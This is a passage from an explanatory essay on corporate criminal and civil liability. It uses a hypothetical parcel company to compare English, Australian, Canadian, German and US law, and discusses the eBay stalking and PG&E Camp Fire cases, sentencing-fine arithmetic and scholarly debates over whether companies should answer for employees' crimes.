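Larkfield's driver commits careless driving when he runs the red light, but the firm does not. English courts hold companies vicariously liable for some road traffic offences, but a court held in 1988 that a company cannot commit an offence that consists of driving. Section 250 makes no difference, because the driver is not a senior manager. It might make a difference if a senior manager ran the light on her way to a business meeting, since her offence would also be the company's if driving there was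 within her authority.

If the pedestrian dies, the driver could be guilty of causing death by careless driving. Larkfield would not be guilty merely because it employed him, unlike the paving company in Massachusetts whose driver reversed over a police officer. A corporate manslaughter charge would need evidence about how Larkfield organised its rounds. A jury might find a gross breach if the directors had set delivery targets that drivers could meet only by speeding and jumping lights, and had ignored dozens of reports of near misses. Larkfield could also be guilty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 of exposing the public to avoidable risks, even if nobody died.

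The guard who breaks a customer's jaw commits a serious assault. Before June 2026, Larkfield would not have been guilty of it because the guard was not the company's directing mind. It is still not guilty now because he is not a senior manager. Whether he was protecting a parcel or pursuing a personal enemy matters in the customer's civil claim, but does not affect Larkfield's criminal liability.

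The answer changes if the order came from higher up. Suppose Larkfield has 60 depots, and a regional manager runs 20 of them. Customers have been threatening staff, so he phones the guard and tells him to break the next troublemaker's jaw as a warning to the others. In English law, a person who orders a crime is as guilty as if he had committed it himself, so the manager is guilty along with the guard.

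Before June 2026, Larkfield would probably have escaped conviction even then, because this manager, like Tesco's regional directors, is a link in a chain of command that the board controls. The 2023 Act would not have changed this, because assault is not an economic crime. Under section 250, Larkfield could probably be convicted. A third of the depots is probably a substantial part of the business. It is harder to say whether the manager acted within his authority. Larkfield never authorised him to order violence, but it did authorise him to tell guards how to deal with difficult customers, and this was a criminal way of doing so. The law firm Freshfields expects it to be enough that a senior manager "engaged in, authorised or permitted" the conduct.

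If the regional manager ordered the attack because the customer was his wife's lover, Larkfield would argue that the order had nothing to do with his authority. The argument would probably succeed, even though the prosecutor would not have to prove that the manager meant to benefit the firm.

The table shows whether a court could convict Larkfield of the offence in each case.

| What happened | Before 29 June 2026 | Since then |
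|---|---|---|
| The driver carelessly runs a red light | No | No |
| A senior manager runs a red light on her way to a business meeting | No | Probably yes |
| The pedestrian dies, largely because directors set reckless delivery targets | Yes, if the breach was gross | Yes, if the breach was gross |
| The guard hits the customer on his own initiative | No | No |
| The regional manager orders the guard to hit him | Probably no | Probably yes |

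### Australia, Canada and Germany

In **Australia**, prosecutors can rely on a company's culture to convict it. Part 2.5 of the federal Criminal Code treats an employee's physical act as the company's if it was within the actual or apparent scope of his employment. If the offence requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, the prosecutor must also show that the company authorised or permitted it. The prosecutor can do this by proving that the board or a high managerial agent took part in the offence or allowed it, that a "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated it, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code's definition of culture includes an attitude or practice in just one part of the business.

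Australia's culture provisions could cover a case that section 250 misses. Suppose no senior manager at Larkfield ever ordered an assault, but supervisors at the depot praised guards who hit troublesome customers and tore up the complaints. Those facts would be good evidence of a culture that encouraged violence. (Most Australian assaults fall under state law, so the federal rule would not normally apply to this one.) On the other hand, when a case is based on a high managerial agent's crime, the company can defend itself by proving that it used due diligence to prevent the crime. Section 250 does not allow that defence. Prosecutors have rarely relied on the culture provisions, presumably because a culture has to be inferred from many events over a long period, while an order is a single event that a witness can describe.

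**Canada** has separate rules for negligence and for crimes that require a guilty mind. Both depend on "senior officers", who play an important role in setting the organisation's policies or manage an important aspect of its activities. For negligence, section 22.1 of the Criminal Code lets the prosecutor combine the conduct of several representatives, who include employees and contractors. The responsible senior officer must also have fallen markedly short of the care reasonably expected to prevent the offence. Larkfield could therefore be guilty of criminal negligence if its drivers' conduct together amounted to that offence and the head of operations had made almost no effort to stop it.

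For crimes that require intent or knowledge, section 22.2 makes the organisation guilty only if a senior officer meant, at least in part, to benefit it. The officer must also have committed the crime, directed others to commit it, or known that a representative was committing or about to commit an offence and failed to take all reasonable steps to stop it. A Canadian court could probably convict Larkfield if the regional manager ordered the assault to keep customers in line. It could also convict if the guard told him about the plan and he said nothing because he thought it would be good for business. It could not convict under this section if he ordered the attack purely out of jealousy.

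**Germany** does not convict companies of crimes. Its criminal law traditionally treats guilt as something only a human being can have. Under the Act on Regulatory Offences, however, authorities can fine a company if someone in a leading position commits a crime or regulatory offence that breaches the company's duties, or that enriches the company or is meant to. Failing to supervise staff properly can itself be a regulatory offence, if proper supervision would have prevented an employee's breach of the company's duties or made it much harder. A company can therefore be fined over a junior employee's wrongful act, but only if a manager failed to supervise properly.

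These fines can be very large because they can take away the company's profit from the wrong as well as punish it. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion over supervisory failures that had allowed it to sell diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Only €5 million of that was punishment, and the other €995 million was meant to remove the economic benefit. A company gains almost nothing from an assault at a parcel depot, so a fine on Larkfield would be far smaller. German authorities would also need to show that the regional manager was senior enough for the company to answer for his order, or that his superiors had failed to supervise him.

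## Whether prosecutors charge, and what each case costs the company

In an American court that attributes any employee's crime to the company, a prosecutor could in principle win a conviction against Larkfield Parcels because its guard broke a customer's jaw to protect a parcel. Most prosecutors would charge only the guard. They have wide discretion over whom to charge, and the Justice Department's guidance discourages federal prosecutors from charging a company over one employee's crime. When they act against a company, they often settle without a conviction.

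### What federal prosecutors consider

Prosecutors begin with the factors that apply to any defendant, such as the strength of the evidence. The Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, part of its manual for prosecutors, lists eleven factors for companies:

1. how serious the offence was and how much it endangered the public
2. how widespread the wrongdoing was, and whether managers took part in it or condoned it
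3. the company's past misconduct
4. its willingness to cooperate, including against its own staff
5. the quality of its compliance programme (its system for preventing and detecting crime)
6. whether it reported the offence promptly and voluntarily
7. what it has done since to put things right
8. the harm a conviction would do to shareholders, employees and others who did nothing wrong
9. whether civil or regulatory action would be enough
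10. whether prosecuting the individuals would be enough
11. the interests of the victims

The factors have no fixed weights, and one of them can override the rest. When the Department judges how widespread the wrongdoing was, it gives the most weight to management's conduct. It advises that it may be wrong to charge a company for "the single isolated act of a rogue employee", particularly if the company has a robust compliance programme. But prosecutors may charge a company even for fairly minor misconduct if many employees took part or senior managers condoned it.

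The guard's punch looks like the act of a rogue employee. If Larkfield's managers had tolerated dozens of beatings, the first two factors would point the other way. (State prosecutors, who handle most assaults, do not have to follow the federal guidance, but they have a similar choice.)

The consequences covered by the eighth factor can matter more than the fine. A convicted company can lose its government contracts, so if Larkfield carried parcels mainly for federal agencies, it might face a modest fine but lose most of its business, and its drivers might lose their jobs. The Department tells prosecutors that nearly every conviction hurts innocent people and that this alone doesn't justify declining to charge. Still, the factor tends to favour large employers, because more people depend on them.

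A company cannot enforce any of this in court. If a prosecutor ignores the guidance and charges Larkfield anyway, a judge will not dismiss the case for that reason.

### Declination, agreement or plea

On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department issued a policy on how companies can earn leniency. According to Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), it was the first to cover all of the Department's criminal work except antitrust. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that it replaced the separate policies of the Department's divisions and local offices. The eleven factors are still in force.

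The best result for a company is a declination, a decision by prosecutors not to charge it. A company can expect one if it voluntarily reports its own offence, cooperates fully and puts things right, and there are no aggravating factors, such as especially serious or widespread wrongdoing. It normally has to give up its profits from the crime and compensate the victims. A report is voluntary only if the company had no existing duty to make it and made it before exposure or an investigation was imminent.

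A company that narrowly misses these conditions can get a non-prosecution agreement, under which it accepts certain obligations and prosecutors file no charge. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* reports that the agreement for a "near miss" lasts less than three years, reduces the penalty by 50 to 75 percent, and does not require the company to pay for an outside monitor. Particularly serious aggravating factors can rule out such an agreement.

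Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but suspend it while the company pays, reforms and reports. If the company meets the terms, they drop the charge. If it breaks them, they can prosecute and use its own admissions against it. The company is convicted only if it pleads guilty or is found guilty.

These deals do not normally protect employees from prosecution. The Department tells prosecutors to pursue provable charges against individuals even if the company offers to plead guilty.

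Suppose a Larkfield billing clerk overstates the weight of a large customer's parcels so that the firm can charge more. If Larkfield's auditors find out first, and the company promptly reports the fraud and repays the customer, prosecutors will probably decline to charge it. If the customer has already gone to the FBI, Larkfield's report comes too late to count as voluntary, and the best outcome it can expect is probably a non-prosecution agreement.

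### Working out a fine

Suppose instead that Larkfield reports nothing and a federal jury convicts it. The clerk's eight false invoices, sent by email, overcharged the customer by a total of $1 million. The judge would start from the advisory federal sentencing guidelines and multiply a base fine by a number that reflects how much the company is to blame.

The **base fine** is the largest of three amounts under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025): the company's gain, the loss it caused at least recklessly, and a figure from a table based on the offence level, which reflects how serious the offence is. Larkfield's gain and the customer's loss are each $1 million. A fraud of this kind starts at level 7, and a $1 million loss adds 14 levels, for a total of 21. The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) apply a new table to offences committed from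 1 November 2026, in which level 21 corresponds to $2 million. That is more than the gain or the loss, so it is Larkfield's base fine. For the same fraud a year earlier, the base fine would be $1.5 million.

Every organisation starts with a culpability score of 5 points. It gains points if senior staff took part in the offence or tolerated it, if it has a recent record of similar misconduct, if it broke a court order, or if it obstructed justice. It loses points for having an effective compliance programme, for reporting itself, and for cooperating and accepting responsibility. Larkfield has 400 employees, the clerk was junior, and no other adjustment applies, so its score stays at 5.

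The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2013 Guidelines Manual* (2013) sets out the multipliers, which have not changed since 1991. A score of 5 gives multipliers of 1.0 and 2.0, so the fine range is $2 million to $4 million. An effective compliance programme subtracts 3 points, so the multipliers fall to 0.4 and 0.8 and the range becomes $800,000 to $1.6 million.

| Facts | Score | Multipliers | Range of fines |
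|---|---|---|---|
| Only the junior clerk is involved | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $2 million to $4 million |
| Larkfield also has an effective compliance programme | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $800,000 to $1.6 million |
| It also reports itself promptly, cooperates and accepts responsibility | −3 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $100,000 to $400,000 |
| The finance director takes part, and Larkfield earns no credit | 8 | 1.6 to 3.2 | $3.2 million to $6.4 million |

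If the finance director took part, Larkfield would normally gain 3 points and lose the credit for its compliance programme. A company can also lose that credit by unreasonably delaying its report to the authorities.

The fine cannot exceed the statutory cap, which would be at least $4 million for eight fraud counts, one for each invoice, at $500,000 a count. The first three ranges fall within that cap, but the top of the last one might exceed it.

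This formula mainly covers economic crimes, such as fraud, bribery and price-fixing. For assault, stalking and most environmental crimes, judges instead set the fine under more general sentencing law.

### Damages and punitive damages

The overcharged customer's ordinary damages are $1 million in every row of the table, because they depend on its loss.

Punitive damages are different because their purpose is to punish. The guard may owe them to the customer whose jaw he broke, but this does not always mean that Larkfield owes them too. Some states make an employer pay punitive damages whenever it is vicariously liable for an outrageous act. Many others require more. Under a widely used rule from the American Law Institute's Restatements, the employer owes punitive damages if any of these is true:

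- the employer or one of its managers authorised the act
- the employee was unfit, and the employer or a manager was reckless in employing or keeping him
- the employee was himself a manager acting within the scope of his employment
- the employer or a manager later ratified (approved) the act

California is stricter about punitive damages. The victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence that an officer, director or managing agent of the company authorised or ratified the wrong, knowingly kept on a dangerous employee, or personally acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Massachusetts allows punitive damages only when a statute provides for them. English courts award them only in a few situations, such as when a defendant calculates that a wrong will earn more than it costs in damages.

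The rules that make punitive damages depend on a manager's involvement resemble the Model Penal Code's test for convicting a company. If the guard acted on his own, Larkfield might owe the customer compensation for medical bills and lost wages but no punitive damages. If a director left the guard at the counter knowing he had beaten three earlier customers, Larkfield might owe punitive damages as well, and a prosecutor would have a better case against the company.

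The U.S. Constitution limits punitive damages. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the customer's ordinary damages were $100,000, punitive damages of $900,000 would be close to the outer limit. The Court also said that when ordinary damages are large, the limit may be a ratio of about one to one. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a later appeal decision that upheld a one-to-one ratio.

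### eBay and the Massachusetts couple

David and Ina Steiner, a married couple in Natick, Massachusetts, publish *EcommerceBytes*, a newsletter about online selling. Senior executives at eBay disliked its coverage of the company. In August 2019 Jim Baugh, a senior director in charge of security, and six members of his team set out to frighten the couple. According to the Justice Department's *eBay Inc. to Pay $3 Million in Connection with Corporate Cyberstalking Campaign*, they sent the Steiners live insects, a funeral wreath and a bloody pig mask, posted advertisements inviting strangers to the house for sex, and travelled to Natick to follow them. The couple noticed they were being followed and called the police. Baugh then lied to investigators, and his team deleted evidence.

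Prosecutors first charged the seven individuals, who all pleaded guilty. Baugh received 57 months in prison. In January 2024 they charged eBay itself with four counts of stalking, one of witness tampering and one of obstructing justice, and deferred the case for three years. In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024), eBay admitted the facts and accepted that it was responsible for its employees' acts. Prosecutors weighed the seriousness of the campaign and the involvement of senior employees against eBay's full cooperation, extensive reforms and lack of a criminal record. The agreement also records that eBay had publicly praised its departing chief executive, Devin Wenig, and paid him more than $40 million in severance.

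eBay agreed to a three-year outside monitor and a $3 million penalty, the statutory maximum at $500,000 for each of the six felonies. Twice the victims' loss might have been a higher cap, since the Steiners were seeking more than $12 million for economic losses in their civil suit, according to a Reuters report in XM's *Victims of eBay harassment campaign can seek punitive damages, US judge rules*. But to use that cap at a trial, prosecutors would have had to prove the loss to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. The 2026 policy would probably not have earned eBay an automatic declination, because the police were investigating before the company could report anything.

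The Steiners sued eBay, several executives and others in 2021. eBay apologised but denied liability. Law360's *EBay Must Face Punitive Damages For Some Stalking Claims* (2024) reported that the company blamed a few "rogue employees". Punitive damages were a major obstacle to a settlement. In November 2024 Judge Patti Saris ruled that California law governed them on two claims, conspiracy and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The ruling helped the couple because Massachusetts law would normally have barred punitive damages.

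The Steiners still had to connect the campaign to senior executives. *Lawsuit of Natick couple harassed by eBay can go to trial* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Saris ruled that a jury could find that eBay's former communications chief, Steve Wymer, had "ratified the conduct" of Baugh. The jury would also have to decide whether Wymer, Wenig and another executive, Wendy Jones, had supervised Baugh negligently or joined a conspiracy. Saris dismissed the claims against a contractor that had supplied one of the security workers. According to the law firm Buchalter (2025), she found that eBay, not the contractor, controlled that worker's daily tasks.

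The parties announced a settlement in February 2026 but could not agree on its written terms, and the judge set a trial for January 2027. They settled again in July 2026. *eBay will pay nearly $50 million* (Willingham, 2026) reported that the couple would receive $48.7 million: $46.15 million from eBay, $2 million from Wenig, $500,000 from Jones and $50,000 from Wymer. eBay and Wenig also agreed to give $7 million to charity.

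eBay's payment to the couple was thus more than 15 times its criminal penalty. Because the case settled, nobody knows what a jury would have awarded or how much of the sum reflects the threat of punitive damages. But the agreement with prosecutors did not allow eBay to deduct the $3 million from what it owed the victims, so it had to pay both.

### Pacific Gas and Electric and the Camp Fire

On 8 November 2018 a worn hook broke on a transmission tower in northern California. The tower was almost a century old and belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the region's main power company. A live cable came loose and set fire to dry vegetation. The fire, called the Camp Fire, destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people.

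The local district attorney argued that PG&E had been criminally negligent in failing to inspect and replace old parts on the line. In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. Its chief executive entered the pleas, but the prosecutor charged no individual. The judge said a human defendant would have faced 90 years in prison. PG&E had to pay a fine of just under $3.5 million, the most California law allowed, and $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation. State law set a basic maximum of $10,000 for each manslaughter count, and surcharges made up most of the fine.

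The victims' civil claims did not depend on those convictions. They relied on negligence and on a California doctrine called inverse condemnation, which makes a utility pay for property damage its equipment causes even if the utility was not careless. PG&E faced such claims from several fires and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. That December, six months before its guilty pleas, it agreed to settle with fire victims for $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares. It settled separately with insurers and local governments.

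The $13.5 billion settlement also covered fires in 2015 and 2017, so comparing it directly with the $3.5 million fine would be misleading. But if only a tenth of it had been for the Camp Fire, that would still be $1.35 billion, nearly 400 times the fine. The fund that distributed the money could pay victims only about 70 percent of the amounts it had approved.

PG&E's fine was small because the maximum was a fixed sum for each count, while the civil claims grew with the number of houses burned. eBay's penalty also reached a fixed maximum. The gap between the fine and the civil claims would be smaller for a large fraud, because the federal maximum can rise to twice the gain or loss.

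### What a conviction proves in a civil case

If a jury convicts Larkfield, American courts will usually not let the company dispute the same facts when the victim sues. This rule, called collateral estoppel or issue preclusion, makes sense because the prosecutor has already proved those facts to a higher standard than the victim would have to meet. It covers only what the jury had to decide to convict. If the jury convicted Larkfield of defrauding the customer, Larkfield could not deny the fraud, but the customer might still have to prove that it lost $1 million.

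A guilty plea is an admission that the victim can use as evidence in a civil suit. Many courts also treat it as conclusive, but some, including those of Massachusetts, let the defendant rebut it. If a federal court convicts a defendant and orders restitution for the offence, a statute bars the defendant from denying the essential facts of the offence when the victim later sues in federal court. The same rule applies in state courts as far as state law allows.

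The admissions in a deferred prosecution agreement can still hurt the company, even though the agreement is not a conviction. eBay had promised not to contradict the agreed facts in litigation, so it could dispute what it owed the Steiners but not whether its employees had stalked them. The executives had made no such promise, and they asked the judge to keep the agreement out of the civil trial, according to a headline listed in Law360's *EBay Settles Bloggers' Stalking Suit Before Trial* (2026).

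An employee's conviction is less useful in a civil suit against his employer. If the driver who ran the red light is convicted, an American court will usually still let Larkfield argue that he was careful, because Larkfield was not a party to his trial. In England, the pedestrian can use the conviction against both the driver and Larkfield, and the court presumes that the driver committed the offence unless they prove otherwise.

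An acquittal does not prevent the victim from suing, because the civil standard of proof is lower and the victim had no control over how the prosecutor presented the case.

### When the two cases overlap

Suppose the pedestrian sues while the driver is awaiting trial for reckless driving. If her lawyer questions him under oath, the Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution lets him refuse to give answers that could help convict him. The civil jury may hold his silence against him, and some courts let the jury hold it against his employer too. Larkfield itself has no right to refuse, because the privilege against self-incrimination does not protect companies. It must hand over its records and find somebody to answer questions on its behalf.

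The driver or Larkfield may therefore ask the judge for a stay, which pauses the civil case until the criminal one is over. Judges may grant one but rarely have to. They consider how far the cases overlap, whether prosecutors have already brought charges, and how much the delay would hurt the victim. The pedestrian may need the money for medical bills, and witnesses' memories fade. But waiting could also help her, because after a conviction she might not have to prove negligence herself.

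Prosecutors sometimes ask for a stay as well, because a defendant could use the civil case to preview their evidence. Civil rules let each side question the other's witnesses at length before trial, which federal criminal rules mostly do not allow.

A company that expects to plead guilty also has a reason to settle with victims first, because its plea would make their claims easier to prove. Prosecutors may give the company credit for compensating victims early, although the Justice Department tells prosecutors that a company may not escape prosecution merely by paying. If a criminal court has ordered Larkfield to pay the overcharged customer $1 million in restitution, any damages the customer later recovers for that loss reduce what Larkfield still owes under the order.

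Bankruptcy affects civil and criminal cases differently. When PG&E filed for bankruptcy, the victims' lawsuits against it stopped automatically, and the victims had to pursue their claims through the bankruptcy process. The filing did not stop the criminal investigation.

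## Why the law treats the two cases differently

Larkfield Parcels will probably have to compensate the customer whose jaw its guard broke over a parcel, but prosecutors will probably charge only the guard. The usual explanation is that damages and punishment have different purposes, yet American federal courts use nearly the same test for a company's civil and criminal liability. Either the difference in purpose matters less than it seems, or the federal rule is wrong. American lawyers have argued about this for more than a century.

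### Damages need a payer, punishment needs someone to blame

The pedestrian whom Larkfield's driver hit has lost $400,000, and somebody will bear that loss whatever a court decides. If Larkfield does not pay, she will bear most of it, because the driver cannot afford to. A court can therefore make Larkfield pay without finding that the company did anything wrong, as long as there is a reason for the company to bear the loss instead of the pedestrian.

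A fine is different because it creates a new loss. The court makes Larkfield worse off on purpose, and the traditional justification is that the defendant deserves it. In *Caring About Corporate “Due Care”*, Luskin (2020) contrasts tort law, which exists mainly to compensate victims, with criminal law, where liability depends on culpability.

If purpose explains the difference, employers should be harder to hold liable in civil cases where the court is trying to punish, and they usually are. Many states allow punitive damages against an employer only if a manager was involved. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, an employer does not owe punitive damages for discrimination that went against its own good-faith efforts to obey the law.

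The Court had gone further the year before, in a case where a lifeguard claimed that her supervisors had sexually harassed her. It allowed an employer to avoid even ordinary damages for some harassment by supervisors if the employer had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct it and the victim had unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaints procedure. The Court reasoned that Title VII was mainly meant to prevent harassment, not to compensate for it. Weissmann and Newman point out in *Rethinking Criminal Corporate Liability* the odd result that it can now be easier to hold a company responsible for an employee's conduct in a criminal case than in a civil one.

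These cases support the explanation, but they also show that the division between civil and criminal law matches it only roughly. Some civil rules are meant to deter, and some criminal offences, such as the strict liability offence of selling the wrong butter, involve hardly any blame.

### Why the employer is the one who pays

The pedestrian needs someone to pay, but this does not show that Larkfield should. The most obvious argument for making Larkfield pay is that it has the money.

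Larkfield can also spread the loss. If it delivers four million parcels a year, it can recover $400,000 by adding ten cents to the price of each. In practice it would buy insurance and pass on the premiums, so thousands of customers would each bear a small part of a loss that could ruin one person.

Finally, liability makes a company pay for the harm its activities cause. Suppose one of Larkfield's routes earns $50,000 a year but causes an average of $60,000 in injuries. Larkfield will keep the route if the victims bear those losses, but will close it or make it safer if Larkfield has to bear them. *Battle for Our Souls* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2023) describes an economic model of accidental harm in which employees cannot afford to pay for all the harm they cause. In that model, unless the company is also liable, it will do too much of the activity that causes the harm.

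The argument from wealth is the weakest of these. It would justify making Larkfield pay for accidents caused by anyone poorer, and the UK Supreme Court has refused to extend vicarious liability on that ground. Loss-spreading has a similar problem, since the pedestrian's own health insurer might spread much of the cost just as well. It also doesn't explain well why a plumber with one apprentice is vicariously liable under the same rule as a supermarket chain.

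Pricing is a better justification because it explains the limits of the rule. A collision on the delivery round is a cost of delivering parcels, but a collision while the driver is helping his sister move a sofa is not. It is uncertain, however, how much having to pay for such harm changes what firms do. Judge Friendly doubted that it would have prevented the drydock accident, and based liability on fairness instead.

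The reasons for making employers pay damages do not carry over easily to criminal fines. A fine does not compensate the victim or spread an existing loss. Setting a price on misconduct is also a poor description of criminal law's purpose, because legislatures want companies not to commit fraud even when the profit would exceed the fine.

### Who bears the fine

Suppose a court fines Larkfield $2 million for a billing clerk's fraud, and Larkfield has one million shares. The fine costs shareholders $2 a share, so a retired teacher who owns 5,000 shares loses $10,000, though she had never heard of the clerk and could not have stopped him. The railroad in *New York Central* objected in 1909 that such fines punish innocent shareholders, and the Supreme Court hardly answered the objection.

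The objection is weaker than it seems, because shareholders pay for damages too. If it is unfair to take $10,000 from the teacher for a fine, it is not obvious why it is fair to take it for the pedestrian's medical bills. The best answer is that damages relieve an innocent person of a loss and divide it among others who, unlike her, receive the profits of the business. A fine takes money from shareholders without relieving anyone's loss, so it needs some other justification, such as preventing future crimes.

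Shareholders have no good claim to money the company gained by fraud. But if Larkfield has already repaid the overcharged customer, the fine goes beyond that gain. The fine may also fall on the wrong people, because some of those who owned shares during the fraud will have sold them.

Employees can lose their jobs when their company is prosecuted. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge fraud. Andersen rejected a deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors indicted it in 2002. Clients "left in droves", according to an article that Luskin cites. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed. Weissmann, who had directed the Justice Department's Enron Task Force, and Newman note that Andersen was already losing clients and might have failed without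 a prosecution, so how much harm the indictment did is uncertain. They also report that the collapse made other companies much more willing to settle.

### The case for the federal rule

Arlen and Kornhauser offer the most developed recent defence of a rule as broad as the federal one. They focus on deliberate wrongdoing, such as fraud and bribery, and their argument starts from the fact that such wrongdoing is hidden.

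A pedestrian hit by a van knows it, but a customer who pays a few dollars too much on each parcel may never find out, and neither may the government. Arlen and Kornhauser cite a study by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), which found that the government rarely detected corporate frauds and that the firm or its employees uncovered more of them. Larkfield has the invoices, the emails and the staff who might talk, so it can look for fraud much more cheaply than the FBI can.

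But Larkfield has little reason to look for the fraud if it is profitable and only the clerk will be punished. The company may even have encouraged him unintentionally, since employees usually commit such crimes to earn more, keep their jobs or win promotion, all of which the company controls. Arlen and Kornhauser conclude that companies should be liable for crimes by employees at every level. The penalty should remove any profit, and companies should be much better off if they report the crime and help to convict the employee.

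They also want the employee to face a real chance of punishment. A $1 million fine with one chance in 1,000 of being imposed has an expected cost of only $1,000, which would not deter anyone who could make $50,000 from the crime.

Another advantage is that the crime is easier to prove, because prosecutors do not have to show what the directors knew. That is difficult in a large firm where nobody writes down an illegal order. The English manslaughter case over the *Herald of Free Enterprise* collapsed because prosecutors had to prove that someone near the top of the company was guilty, and could not.

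Because one junior employee's crime is enough to make a company criminally liable, few companies dare to go to trial, and this gives prosecutors a great deal of power. Weissmann and Newman give examples of what prosecutors have obtained in return for not pursuing a conviction. One agreement required a horse-racing association to install slot machines, or try to have someone else do so, and the state expected the revenue to help pay for public schools. In another case, a prosecutor reportedly insisted that a drug company endow a professorship at the university he had attended.

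### Can a company be to blame for a crime it tried to stop?

Weissmann and Newman's main objection is about culpability. Suppose an executive expects a subpoena and gets her assistants to shred documents. The company had strict rules and good systems to prevent this, and it soon discovers what they did and turns them over to the government. Under the federal rule, the company can still be guilty. Weissmann and Newman think its main fault was hiring someone who later committed a crime, and that this does not justify society's harshest condemnation.

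They would require prosecutors to prove, as an extra element of the offence, that the company lacked reasonably effective policies to prevent the crime. They compare a careful company to a defendant whose mental illness leaves him unable to control his actions. The comparison is strained, because a company chooses to work through employees and keeps the profits, while the defendant did not choose his illness. Their stronger argument draws on the Justice Department's own agreements, which typically give a company 48 to 72 hours to disown an employee's statement that contradicts the agreed facts. The Department would not need such a clause if it thought every employee's statement was the company's own.

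In *When Should the Master Answer?*, Silver (2023) gives a philosophical version of the objection. Silver adopts the legal philosopher Antony Duff's view that a criminal trial calls a person to answer for a wrong. The defendant must either admit guilt or explain his actions in the hope of justifying or excusing them.

Suppose an employee threatens to expose a government official's affair unless he awards her firm a contract. She can explain why she chose blackmail over an honest bid, but Silver argues that the firm cannot. It may know what tempted her, and may even have created the temptation. Its spokesperson has authority to give the firm's reasons for its own decisions, but nobody else at the firm can settle what her reasons were, because they are hers. Silver concludes that the firm is not answerable for the blackmail and that a rule convicting it automatically is unjustified.

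A defender of the rule might reply that the firm and its employees are not really separate. Silver answers that a firm cannot deserve punishment unless it is a separate agent with reasons of its own.

Silver's argument depends on one theory of criminal responsibility, and Silver sets deterrence aside, so the argument does not rebut Arlen and Kornhauser's. It also leaves room to convict a firm for its own decisions, and Silver accepts that firms can be criminally responsible on some other basis. The firm may be unable to say why its employee chose blackmail, but it can say why it offered her a huge bonus for winning the contract and never checked how she won it.

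### Is there anything left to deter?

Federal courts defend the rule as a way of making companies monitor their employees. Luskin argues that if the aim is to make companies take reasonable care, a company that proves it did so has already done everything the rule is meant to achieve. In his view, convicting that company deters nothing and only shifts the cost of the crime to someone who can pay, which may justify damages but not a conviction. He therefore proposes a due-care defence, which the company would have to prove. Federal law does not now allow one.

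Luskin finds support in Justice Stevens's dissent in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996). A man had used a car for sex with a prostitute, and the state confiscated it, including the share that belonged to his wife, who had done nothing wrong. Stevens thought that taking her share could not deter anything if she had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the offence. The majority let the state keep the car, so the case does not show that Luskin's principle is the law.

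The logic is sound if "reasonable care" covers everything a company can do to prevent crime. In practice a court would probably look at the compliance programme, and Arlen and Kornhauser argue that much of what leads employees to break the law lies outside it. Suppose Larkfield trains its clerks every month not to falsify invoices, but pays bonuses only at depots where revenue grows by 15 percent a year. The training might satisfy a jury even if the bonuses caused the fraud. A company that is liable however much care it took has a reason to reconsider the bonuses as well as the training.

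### How strict liability can discourage monitoring

The federal rule has a problem even if deterrence is all that matters. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) pointed out that monitoring affects a company's expected fines in two opposite ways. It deters employees from committing crimes, because they are more likely to be caught. It also makes the government more likely to discover the crimes they still commit, for which the company is liable.

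A company's expected fines equal the number of crimes times the chance that the government detects each one times the fine for each. The table uses invented numbers and a fine of $1 million per crime.

| | Crimes | Chance of detection | Expected number of fines | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield does not monitor | 10 | 10% | 1 | $1 million |
| Larkfield monitors | 6 | 40% | 2.4 | $2.4 million |

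Monitoring has prevented four crimes, as the government wants, but it has also raised Larkfield's expected fines by $1.4 million, so its managers will not monitor if they care only about money.

The government can change this by reducing the fine for companies that monitor. Before counting the cost of monitoring, Larkfield saves money only if 2.4 reduced fines total less than one standard fine, so each must be below 1 ÷ 2.4, or about 42 percent, of the standard fine. If monitoring costs $200,000, Larkfield can spend no more than $800,000 on the 2.4 fines, so each must be below a third of the standard fine.

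By this measure, the compliance credit in the federal sentencing guidelines is barely enough. In the earlier example of the billing clerk it reduced the range of fines to 40 percent. Here it would bring Larkfield's expected fines down to $960,000, a saving of $40,000, which would not cover the monitoring. The larger reduction for companies that also report themselves and cooperate makes a real difference. It cut the range in the earlier example to between 5 and 10 percent. Even if Larkfield reported all six crimes, six fines at 10 percent would come to $600,000. (Larkfield would also have to repay more victims, so it might need a still larger reduction.)

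The perverse effect depends on how many crimes monitoring prevents. If monitoring cut the crimes from ten to two, Larkfield would expect to pay only 0.8 of a fine and would gain from monitoring even without a discount. At 40 percent detection, Larkfield would break even if 2.5 crimes remained.

The effect also depends on the crimes being hidden, which helps to explain why strict liability works better for accidents. Pedestrians nearly always know when a van has hit them, so better driver training doesn't reveal collisions that would otherwise have stayed secret. If training reduces Larkfield's collisions from ten to six, at $400,000 each, the company's bill falls from $4 million to $2.4 million.

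Luskin uses Arlen's point to support a due-care defence. In this example the defence would work, because Larkfield would spend $200,000 on monitoring to avoid conviction and $1 million in expected fines. Arlen herself rejects this defence and prefers to keep the company liable but reduce its penalty. She and Kornhauser also object that a company with a complete defence has no reason to report the crime or help convict the employee, and that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a compliance programme was effective.

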